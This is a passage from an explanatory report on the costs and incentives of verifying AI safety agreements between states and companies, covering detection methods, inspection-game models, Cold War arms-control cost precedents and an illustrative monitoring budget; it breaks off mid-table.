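# The costs and incentives of verifying AI safety agreements

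## AI safety agreements and how compliance is checked

An AI safety agreement is a promise between states, or between AI companies, to limit, slow or disclose some of their work on advanced AI systems. Verification is the process of checking whether a party keeps its promise. It involves gathering evidence, judging it and reporting the result. Monitoring is the evidence-gathering part, and can include inspections, sensors, chip records or interviews with staff.

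Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size before it starts. When B sends its first list, A can accept it without checking, which costs nothing. A can also buy satellite images and have analysts look for data centres that B left off. Or it can press for the right to send inspectors into B's data centres, which costs much more and which B will probably grant only if it can inspect A's. B has the same options for checking A's list. Each state wants to spend enough to detect violations, but no more than the agreement is worth to it.

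During training, a developer builds a model's abilities by running it over enormous quantities of data and adjusting it along the way. Frontier training means runs at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. A and B measure scale in compute, the amount of calculation a run uses, which is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. If A and B set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a round figure for illustration), 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to reach it.

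Compute appeals to people who design agreements because it is bulky. Running 30,000 chips takes a building, a power supply and a cooling system, whereas someone can carry an idea for a better algorithm in their head. But a compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that a state could prove that its model stayed under a limit on operations without anyone having shown that the limit addresses the risk.

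### Who does what

Any arrangement for checking compliance with an AI safety agreement has four roles. The monitor checks whether a state or company, the monitored party, is complying. The payer funds the monitoring, and the beneficiary is whoever it makes safer or better informed.

One actor can hold several of these four roles. If A and B inspect each other at their own expense, each state is monitor, monitored party, payer and beneficiary. If B agrees to cover the costs of A's inspectors, B pays to be inspected. A third state that neither signs the agreement nor contributes to it, but would suffer if a dangerous system escaped human control, is only a beneficiary. It is free-riding, which means benefiting from monitoring that others pay for.

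A company can hold more than one role in an agreement. A developer is both the monitored party and the payer when it hires an outside firm to test its safeguards, or when it pays for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. The monitor can also be a competitor of the monitored party, as A and B are by definition, so it gains when the monitored party falls behind. These overlaps give a monitor reasons to check less carefully than it should, or to look at things the agreement doesn't cover.

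### From declaration to response

Verifying the agreement between A and B takes four steps: declaration, checking, finding and response. In the declaration, B reports which runs it carries out, in which data centres and with how much compute.

Baker and colleagues divide checking into two jobs, according to whether the monitored party has declared its use of compute. For declared runs, the monitor confirms that the model came from the computation the party described and that it has any properties the agreement requires. For undeclared runs, the monitor has to account for everything else the party's known data centres were doing, and satisfy itself that the party has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The search for undeclared runs is harder to finish because it amounts to proving that something does not exist.

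The finding is a judgment on the evidence and does not require detecting a forbidden run in progress. For example, B might refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could presume that such a refusal indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could write the agreement so that refusing is itself a violation.

Response is what the other parties do next, such as protesting, imposing sanctions or restarting their own training. It comes after verification, but the earlier steps achieve little without it, and it must come in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable", meaning that the signs appear before the violator gains any meaningful advantage and that the monitor is very likely to notice them. The response window is the time between the start of a secret violation and the moment when a response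 would come too late. The detection probability is the chance that the monitor finds a violation in time to matter. If B's secret run takes 97 days and A can do nothing useful once B has the finished model, an accurate report on day 200 adds nothing to the detection probability.

### Three families of methods

Wasil and colleagues describe ten detection methods and sort them by whose cooperation the monitor needs. A state can use five of them on its own. Arms controllers call these national technical means, and remote sensing is the most familiar example. Commercial satellites can resolve details smaller than a metre, enough to identify specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras detect the heat from large numbers of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to assess states' reports about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections.

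Three more methods work only if the monitored state grants access. In a data centre inspection, inspectors enter the building, estimate its computing capacity and check that the hardware conforms to the agreement. But they cannot tell from counting chips what the chips have been computing. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors would probably also need chips that log their activity to identify an unauthorised training run.

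The last two methods work through hardware, so they depend on the companies that make advanced chips. Under chip-based reporting, a chip automatically sends a notification when someone uses it for an unauthorised purpose. Nobody yet knows how well some of these hardware methods would work in practice, whereas states have used satellites and inspectors for decades.

Baker and colleagues instead divide verification into six layers of evidence. One layer is security features built into chips. Two are devices that the monitor attaches to the chips from outside: taps on the data passing between them, and sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.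 The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, but the chip and device layers need substantial research before states could trust them. If A and B signed an agreement now, they would therefore rely mostly on satellites, inspectors and informants.

### Why a state might sign and then cheat

Game theorists describe the temptation to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

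| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A violates | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two states, A and B, have an AI safety agreement. If A complies, B gets a payoff of 3 by complying or 5 by cheating. If A cheats, B gets 0 by complying or 1 by cheating. B does better by cheating in either case, and so does A, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Baker and colleagues describe the same worry: states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do likewise, because restraining themselves alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

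Monitoring lowers the expected payoff from cheating. Assume that A resumes its own training as soon as it catches B, so that a violation found in time leaves both sides with 1. If the probability of detection is p, B's expected payoff from cheating on a compliant A is 5(1 − p) + 1p, or 5 − 4p. Complying still gives B 3, so B does better by complying once p exceeds one half. This is deterrence by detection, in which the prospect of discovery keeps a party honest. If it works well, the monitor may never catch anyone.

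The one-half threshold depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. If a secret lead in AI were worth 21 to B instead of 5, A would need a detection probability above 90% to deter cheating. If the lead were still worth 5 but A could add a sanction that left B with −5 instead of 1 when caught cheating, a probability above 20% would be enough. A severe sanction can therefore replace some monitoring, provided that B believes A will impose it.

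Good monitoring makes mutual compliance stable, because two states that expect each other to comply have no reason to cheat. But it does not remove distrust, and mutual cheating also remains stable unless monitoring is perfect. If state A expects state B to cheat, A is certain to get a payoff of 1 by cheating too. By complying, A gets 1 if it catches B in time and 0 if it does not, for an average of p, the probability of catching B in time.

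Whether frontier AI fits the table depends mostly on the 5, the payoff for cheating. If B's leaders thought that a rushed system might escape their control, that payoff would shrink, and below 3 they would no longer be tempted to cheat. Baker and colleagues rely on this possibility when they cite arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can bring even rival powers to cooperate. War on the Rocks (2026), in an analysis of US-China talks, is more doubtful because nobody knows how large the military advantages of AI will be, and great powers that are unsure of those advantages are likely to resist any constraint on pursuing them.

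### Where things stand in December 2026

The best-known commitment by AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported it as a voluntary undertaking, and the National Law Review sets out the contents of its single page. Each company is to have four layers of control:

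1. internal controls that track what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that tests whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company acts on them.

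Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, carries no penalties, and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The signatories did not define an independent auditor, decide who would pay for one, or promise to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text does raise the possibility of legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

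Of the four steps, the accord provides for checking and for a finding, which goes to the company's own board. No company has to declare anything to a rival or a government, and no outsider has agreed to respond if a company falls short. The four layers also don't limit how much any company may train.

Talks between the United States and China have produced even less that anyone could check. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating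 about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

War on the Rocks points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any verification or enforcement mechanism. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States used that hotline during the 1967 and 1973 Arab-Israeli wars to avoid miscalculation. But a hotline carries only what each government chooses to send, and A had the same problem with B's list of training runs, because B wrote it.

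Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. A monitor would have little to check compliance against. No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. When a reporter asked Trump what the minimal safeguards he favoured would include, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported.

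The two governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Bessent's stated aims for the dialogue as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the direct channel for serious incidents, with no mention of inspection among them.

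An agreement like the one between A and B would need much more, and its drafters would face three questions. The first is how the burden of checking affects compliance. The deterrence calculation above took the probability of detection as given, but A needs money and staff to detect violations, and B's inspectors, admitted in return, may take home A's secrets. The second is what changes when the monitor is a competitor, since A and B can each gain from what they learn in the other's data centres and from the other's delays. The third is whether the monitor, the monitored party or someone else should pay.

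## What verification costs and who bears each cost

When party A's inspectors spend a week at one of party B's data centres, A pays for their flights and salaries. B pays people to escort them and may have to stop some of its chips. The inspectors may also see things unrelated to the agreement, and they may reach the wrong conclusion. These are all costs of the visit, but they fall on different parties, and a method that reduces one often increases another.

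### Four kinds of cost

Resource cost is the money, staff, equipment and computing power that the parties spend on verification. Unless they agree otherwise, each party pays for its own people and for whatever verification requires on its own premises. For example, the inspecting party buys its inspectors' plane tickets, and the host provides escorts and interpreters.

The burden on the monitored party's work is the value of the work that party loses because of verification. B bears it when it shuts down a hall so that inspectors can count chips, when it slows the links between its machines to satisfy a limit, or when its chips repeat an old computation instead of starting a new one. If A repeats the computation on its own chips, that is a resource cost to A. The burden can exceed the price of sending inspectors. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance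 Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) put the disruption from inspecting a factory at between $100,000 and $5 million, and the price of sending ten inspectors to a suspected site in the Soviet bloc at between $40,000 and $115,000.

Disclosure cost is the harm to the monitored party when monitoring reveals secrets unrelated to compliance. B bears it, though some of the secrets may belong to B's customers. A party can spend money to prevent this harm, which turns part of the disclosure cost into resource cost. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors took up permanent posts at a missile plant in Magna, Utah. The US government then improved communications security in the surrounding area to keep the inspectors from picking up unrelated data. According to the Congressional Budget Office, this reportedly cost about $100 million for the one site.

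The cost of errors has two parts. A missed violation hurts the parties that kept the agreement, and also outsiders who never signed it. A false alarm hurts a party that was complying and now has to prove it, and it uses up the monitor's time as well. Let v be the chance of a violation in a given year, p the detection probability, and L the loss from a violation that nobody catches in time. Let n be the number of false alarms in the year and F the cost of settling each one. The expected cost of errors for the year is then

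v(1 − p)L + nF

A more sensitive monitor raises p, but usually raises n too.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained software to recognise the work the operator had declared and flag anything else. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

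That is an excellent result for one chip, but if each of the 30,000 chips in the earlier example raised false alarms at that rate, the monitor would receive about 3,400 an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and it could plausibly be anywhere from one every 90 minutes to one every two weeks. Even the lowest rate would mean about 90 alarms an hour across the 30,000 chips. The monitor would probably have to ignore lone alarms and look for many chips raising them together, which makes sense because a large training run uses many chips at once. An experiment on one chip can't show how well that would work.

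The monitor's mistakes also cause false alarms. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings used to train the software on expected activity, the software signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

### Counting chips

Physical inspection needs little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips and set up cameras to check that none leave as soon as the host let them in.

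*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspections of American chips sold abroad. Officials from the US Commerce Department, or auditors it accredits, would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, along with the inventory records, with what the owner had reported. Some overseas data centres already have to keep inventory logs and report to the department twice a year, so the visit itself would be most of their added resource cost. The disclosure cost would be low, because a chip count doesn't show what the chips compute.

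*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspections as deployable now but notes that they take many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. States can monitor a site continuously by stationing inspectors there permanently, as the United States did for arms control at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. It kept about 30 people there, rotating them roughly every three weeks, at a cost the Congressional Budget Office put at $10–20 million a year. US consumer prices are now about 2.5 times their 1990 level, so a similar post today might cost $25–50 million a year.

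Inspectors can only count chips that they know about, and finding the others is a separate expense. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal which building it is in. Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so a determined state could find more.

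The added cost of the search depends on the agreement's compute threshold. Satellites reliably detect sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If better algorithms let someone train a dangerous system with fewer chips, the agreement would need a lower threshold, and the monitor would have to search far more ordinary-looking buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors could break the agreement, but they do not estimate the increase.

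### Re-running declared work

To check that a training run matches B's declaration, a monitor can repeat part of it and compare the results, at a cost that depends on how much it repeats. *OVIG* (2026) tested a scheme in which a five-member committee repeats sampled stretches of training and the company doing the training puts down a deposit. The overhead fell as the committee sampled less, although there is a limit to how small the sample can be. The measurements come from a single consumer graphics card, so they are weak evidence of the cost at frontier scale.

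If five committee members each repeat 2% of a run, together they add roughly 10% to the computing it needs. For the 97-day run on 30,000 chips, that means about 3,000 more chips working for the same 97 days.

Re-running is also awkward because the monitor needs B's code, data and model. One answer is a jointly trusted data centre, which both sides have secured and believe will not leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues think small clusters of chips might be enough, and list building them among the remaining tasks, but their comparison of verification methods includes no prices. It also isn't obvious who should pay, because the facility serves both parties and isn't on either's premises in the usual sense. A and B have to agree on this before anyone can start building.

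A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets B show that it performed a specified computation without revealing its model or data. B produces a short certificate, which A can check in seconds or less. Producing the certificate takes B much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares systems that prove single steps of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), proving one step took two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

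If the same overhead applied to the 97-day run, B's 30,000 chips would need about 266 years to prove it. Some proofs need less computation, but they establish less. Xia and colleagues describe one that certifies how well a finished model scores on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, and it took 131 seconds to cover the relevant operations for a 13-billion-parameter model. But A can't learn from that score how much compute B used, which is what A and B agreed to limit.

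### Devices on the network

Another approach is to record everything that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on the cables connecting the site to the outside world. The device computes a short fingerprint of each batch of traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the monitor, while the monitored party keeps the traffic. If the monitor later wants to check a batch, the monitored party must produce data that match the fingerprint, and both sides use a separate secure facility to compare the data with the declared work.

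Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. At a site with 100,000 chips, the largest expense would be the disks that store the traffic. The monitored party would own these disks, which would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. Checking is cheap by comparison because it needs only a small random sample. If the monitored party has misreported one batch in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing it, however much traffic the site handles.

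These are design estimates, and nobody has yet tested the device. It relies on physical monitoring of the whole building to make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves it. The monitoring and the secure facility are additional expenses.

### Mechanisms in the chip

Security features inside the chips could give the monitor the most detailed evidence, but old chips may lack them. Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace insecure chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, more than a hundred times as much as the disks for the network device. Waiting for owners to replace their chips on their usual schedule would save most of that money, but the monitor would have to rely on other methods for years.

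Retrofitting might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on, a secure processor, in less than two years. The processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip and could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. But Scher and Thiergart think the great majority of the methods they survey still need years of research and development.

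They also describe a much simpler measure that requires little spending on equipment and no access to code. The parties could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips, and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Almost the entire cost is the burden on B, which would lose the ability to do any large training on those chips, including training that the agreement permits.

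Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that letting inspectors see more can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If A and B needed an agreement this year, they could have one, but verifying it would depend largely on disclosing secrets. After several years of research, they could spend more on equipment and reveal less.

### Paying before there is an agreement

The cost of designing a network device is fixed, whether the device monitors one data centre or a hundred. Inspectors' salaries are a running cost that lasts as long as the agreement and grows with the number of sites. Most of the methods above have a large fixed cost that someone must pay before any agreement exists, since governments are unlikely to sign a treaty that depends on an untested machine.

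Suppose that developing a set of verification devices costs $1 billion. If states use the devices for one ten-year agreement, development adds $100 million to the cost of each year. If they use them for four such agreements, it adds $25 million to each year of each agreement. The fourth agreement costs less to verify than the first because someone has already paid to develop the devices. Unless states arrange to share the development cost, it falls on whoever starts early, and the others can copy or borrow the result.

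More money cannot fully make up for a late start. A government that begins a two-year project to develop verification technology when negotiations open may have nothing to install when they end.

The nuclear test treaties of the 1970s show how early spending on verification can work. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties in 1974 and 1976 that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate held off ratifying them because of doubts about verification. The US Department of Energy developed a method of burying a cable near the bomb and measuring how fast the explosion destroyed it. American inspectors tried the method at a Soviet test site in 1988, before either treaty was in force. It measured the size of an explosion to within about 30%, whereas distant seismic sensors were typically wrong by 50% or more.

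On-site measurement was expensive to repeat. The Congressional Budget Office expected the test treaties to cost the United States $50–100 million a year, even though it assumed American teams would monitor only two to six Soviet explosions a year. But the monitors learned about the local rock from each measurement. After several years, that knowledge might have made distant sensors just as accurate at the same site, and the on-site inspections could have stopped. The office assumed that the visits would continue anyway, if only for their symbolic value.

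The search for hidden chips could follow a similar pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Tracking is feasible because a few firms make most advanced chips. The search would then be an entry cost, but tracking would add a running cost.

### What the United States expected to pay in 1990

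As far as the literature here shows, no government has published a costing for an AI agreement comparable to the 1990 study by the Congressional Budget Office. That study covered five accords: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on long-range nuclear weapons, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the two nuclear test treaties and an agreement on chemical weapons. Several were still under negotiation. The office started from the draft texts, interviewed officials in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere, and used the bills from the 1987 missile treaty wherever it could. It estimated what a private firm would charge to do all the work. The actual effect on the federal budget would have been smaller, because the government was already paying for some of the inspectors and aircraft.

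The office estimated that all five accords together would have one-time costs of $645 million to $3.03 billion and running costs of $190–660 million a year, in 1990 dollars. Research and development made up roughly a fifth of the one-time costs. START accounted for more than half of both totals, and its figures show how the costs were split between inspecting and being inspected. The table groups the office's own items.

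| START: costs to the United States, millions of 1990 dollars | One-time | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying its own weapons and silos | 260–1,090 | none |
| Being inspected | 70–400 | 61–285 |
| Inspecting the Soviet Union | 25–175 | 28–82 |
| Research and development | 50–150 | none |
| Planning, management and analysis | 5–15 | 10–25 |

Being inspected would have cost the United States two to three and a half times as much each year as inspecting the Soviet Union, partly because of the rules on who paid for what. The inspecting country paid its own staff and their travel to the border. The host paid for everything after that, including domestic flights, meals, lodging and escorts. At the permanent sites, the host also built the fences, roads and inspectors' living quarters. The United States needed 50 to 60 Americans for each rotation of Soviet inspectors, but sent only about 30 people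 to Votkinsk.

Negotiators can change such rules. Under the nuclear test treaties, the inspecting country was to pay for nearly everything except the construction of lodging.

The totals also depended on what each government thought it needed. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray machine to check that no banned missile was leaving inside the casing of a permitted one. The machine cost roughly $40 million, including its development. The Soviet Union relied on visual inspection. It also saved money by sending many of its inspectors on ordinary Aeroflot flights, though this made their inspections less of a surprise.

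European governments saved even more by rejecting permanent inspection posts. Many feared losing technical secrets from their arms factories, so the draft treaty on conventional forces left the posts out. Verifying the treaty would have cost the United States $25–100 million a year, a quarter as much as verifying START.

Two of the study's choices make verification look cheaper than it otherwise would. It left out spy satellites, which were secret and cost up to $1.75 billion each, on the grounds that the United States already collected most of the images it needed for other reasons. It also left out the cost of destroying American chemical weapons, $3.4 billion or more, because Congress had ordered their destruction before the talks showed promise. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI agreement will also have to decide which expenses to attribute to it. If a company would have kept inventory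 records or hired security guards anyway, those expenses shouldn't be counted.

The office also expected START and the treaty on conventional forces to eventually cut US defence spending by at least $9 billion a year, many times the cost of verifying them. But most of the one-time costs would come in the first two or three years, before the full savings, so the accords could have increased spending at first.

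### A budget for thirty data centres

Suppose that A and B agree to monitor 30 large data centres with 100,000 chips each. That is 3 million chips, about as many as Epoch AI could locate. The illustrative budget below is in 2026 dollars. The inspection figures are the midpoints of the 1990 ranges for Votkinsk and Magna, multiplied by 2.5 for inflation. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | $ million a year | Who pays if A and B agree nothing |
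|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | A team like the one at Votkinsk at every site, $37.5m each | 1,125 | Monitor |
| Hosting the inspectors | Escorts and upkeep as at Magna, $62.5m a site | 1,875 | Monitored party |
| Re-running 1% of the work | 30,000 chips in jointly trusted data centres, $2 per chip-hour | 525 | Nobody |
| Lost computing | 1% of the sites' chip-hours, $2 each | 525 | Monitored party |
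| Storing network traffic | $25m of disks a site, with a life of five years | 150 | Monitored party |
| Settling false alarms | One a day at each site, $10,000 each | 110 | Both |
| Satellite images, analysis and management | A round guess | 100 | Monitor |
| Development | $1 billion over ten years | 100 | Whoever starts first |
| Total | | 4,510 | |

Monitoring would cost about $4.5 billion a year in total, or $150 million per site. By default, the monitored party pays more than half, mostly for escorts. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's 2026 report *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The monitoring budget is 0.6% of that. The true percentage is probably a little lower, because Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July, and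 Alphabet has also raised its own. Not all of the investment goes to AI, but even if only half did, monitoring would cost little more than 1% of the AI investment.

The least certain number is the 1% of computing assumed lost to monitoring. At the assumed price, the 30 sites produce about $53 billion in chip-hours a year, so even small interruptions are expensive. If operators lost 10% of their chip-hours instead, the total cost would double to about $9.2 billion. Flying in more inspectors costs much less than stopping the machines, so limiting interruptions may save more money than cutting staff.

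The table does not include the cost of disclosure. If every site needed as much protection as Magna did, the shielding alone would cost $7.5 billion at today's prices, more than the entire first-year budget. Data centres may need less because their operators already guard them against spies, or more because a resident inspector at an AI site is much closer to the secrets than one who watches lorries leave a missile plant. The shielding figure also excludes losses from any secrets that get out anyway.

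The budget also leaves out most of the world's chips. Monitoring all 20.2 million at the same cost per chip would take about $30 billion a year, or 4% of the four companies' planned investment. The real figure would be higher because many of the remaining chips are in smaller buildings, where each team of inspectors would monitor fewer chips.

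## How the cost of inspection affects compliance

A can decide before each visit whether an inspection is worth its cost, although the budget for thirty data centres assumes that A will keep paying for inspections every year. B can try to predict A's decision, and the more expensive A finds inspections, the more reason B has to think it could cheat without being inspected. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the early research on it to the Cold War, when the aim was to monitor arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

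### The inspection game

In each round of the game, B chooses whether to comply or violate. A chooses whether to inspect, without seeing B's choice. An inspection costs A an amount c. If A misses a violation, A loses d and B gains g. If A detects a violation, B incurs a penalty f. Assume for now that an inspection always detects a violation, and does so early enough to prevent any harm. Assume also that c is less than d, so that A would want to inspect if it knew B was violating the agreement.

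| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A inspects | A loses c, B gets 0 | A loses c, B loses f |
| A does not inspect | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A loses d, B gains g |

The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. Fixed choices are unstable because if A always inspected, B would always comply, and A could save money by stopping. B would then start to violate, which would give A a reason to inspect again.

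Let v be the probability that B violates. Inspecting costs A c whatever B does, and not inspecting costs A an average of vd. A is willing to do sometimes one and sometimes the other only if these are equal, which gives

v = c/d

Let q be the probability that A inspects. B gets 0 by complying. By violating, it gets g with probability 1 − q and loses f with probability q, an average of g(1 − q) − fq. Setting this equal to 0 gives

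q = g/(g + f)

The one-half threshold in the earlier prisoner's dilemma comes from the same formula. There, B gained 2 by cheating if A missed it and lost 2 if A found it, so g/(g + f) was 2/4.

Now suppose that c = 1, d = 10, g = 4 and f = 6. B violates 10% of the time and A inspects 40% of the time. A loses an average of 1.0 per round, 0.4 from inspections and 0.6 from violations that happen when it doesn't inspect. B averages 0, the same as it would get by always complying.

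If the cost of an inspection doubles to 2, B's violation rate doubles to 20%, but A still inspects 40% of the time. The higher cost at first makes A want to inspect less, but any rate below 40% makes violating profitable for B. B then violates more often, until inspections are worth their new cost to A.

States choose deliberately whether to comply, and the equilibrium doesn't require them to randomize. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, points out that approximately the same frequencies emerge when each side knows its own payoffs but is slightly unsure of the other's. B's leaders then make a definite choice for reasons that A can't fully see. On this reading, 10% is the chance that A should assign to B's cheating.

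Real inspections also miss some violations. If an inspection detects a violation with probability λ, the violation rate becomes c/(λd) and the inspection rate becomes g/(λ(g + f)). If λ were 50%, violations would rise from 10% to 20% and inspections from 40% to 80%. Halving the detection probability raises the violation rate as much as doubling the cost of an inspection. If λ fell below 40%, A couldn't deter B even by inspecting every time. A visit that only counts chips might well have a detection probability that low.

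### Costs to the monitor and costs to the monitored party

The formula for violations includes A's cost of inspecting but not B's costs of hosting the inspectors, such as escorts, idle chips and leaked secrets. If B bears these costs whether or not it is cheating, they don't make cheating more attractive. But they strongly affect whether B joins an agreement.

How the bill is divided can therefore affect compliance even when the total stays the same. In the budget for thirty data centres, A's default share was about $1.3 billion a year. Suppose that a missed violation would cost A $130 billion, and that A decides each year whether to pay for monitoring. B would then violate with a probability of about 1%. If A also had to pay for hosting its inspectors, its bill would rise to about $3.2 billion and the probability of a violation to about 2.4%. The $130 billion is an assumption, but the larger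 bill would make violations almost two and a half times as likely whatever the figure.

### Why a larger penalty may not reduce violations

Doubling B's penalty from 6 to 12 reduces A's inspections from 40% to 25% and leaves violations at 10%. Tsebelis demonstrated this effect with police officers and speeding drivers. A higher fine would reduce speeding, as most people expect, if the police patrolled as often as before, but they patrol less.

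With the higher penalty and a 40% chance of inspection, B would lose an average of 2.4 by violating, so it would stop. A would then have no violations to catch and would inspect less. If A's inspection rate fell below 25%, B would gain by violating again. The inspection rate settles at 25%, where B is indifferent between complying and violating. B's violation rate returns to 10%, which still leaves A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting because A's costs haven't changed. A still loses 1.0 per round, since it spends less on inspections but misses more of the violations.

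Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but police have less reason to patrol when drivers slow down. Rewarding good behaviour has the same problem. If B got something extra for complying, A could inspect less often, and violations would return to their old level. Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries and to economic sanctions between states. To reduce violations, he recommends changing the monitor's payoffs. For A, that could mean cheaper inspections or career penalties for officials who miss violations.

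The result depends on A gaining nothing from B's penalty. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version of the game, the inspector keeps the fine, so a higher fine makes inspections more profitable and violations rarer. If A received the 6 that B loses, violations would fall from 10% to 6.25%, and doubling the penalty would reduce them to about 4.5%. To arrange this, B could put down a deposit that A keeps if it finds a violation, but then A would also profit from reporting violations that had not occurred.

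Tsebelis drew some support from a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is equally consistent with a deterrent effect hidden by poor data.

### Inspections guaranteed in advance

Tsebelis also argues that police can't keep patrolling more often than the equilibrium rate, because drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to relax. This holds only if the police are free to relax. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes the case where they aren't, which game theorists call inspector leadership and which the mathematician Michael Maschler analysed in 1966. The inspector commits to a random schedule of inspections before the other party decides what to do, and is better off for doing so.

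Suppose A binds itself to inspect B 41% of the time. B would then lose an average of 0.1 per round by violating, so it complies. A's only loss is the cost of its inspections, 0.41 per round. This is less than half of what A loses when it decides case by case whether to inspect, and B is no worse off.

| A's policy | A inspects | B violates | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides each time | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
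| Decides each time, penalty doubled | 25% | 10% | 1.0 |
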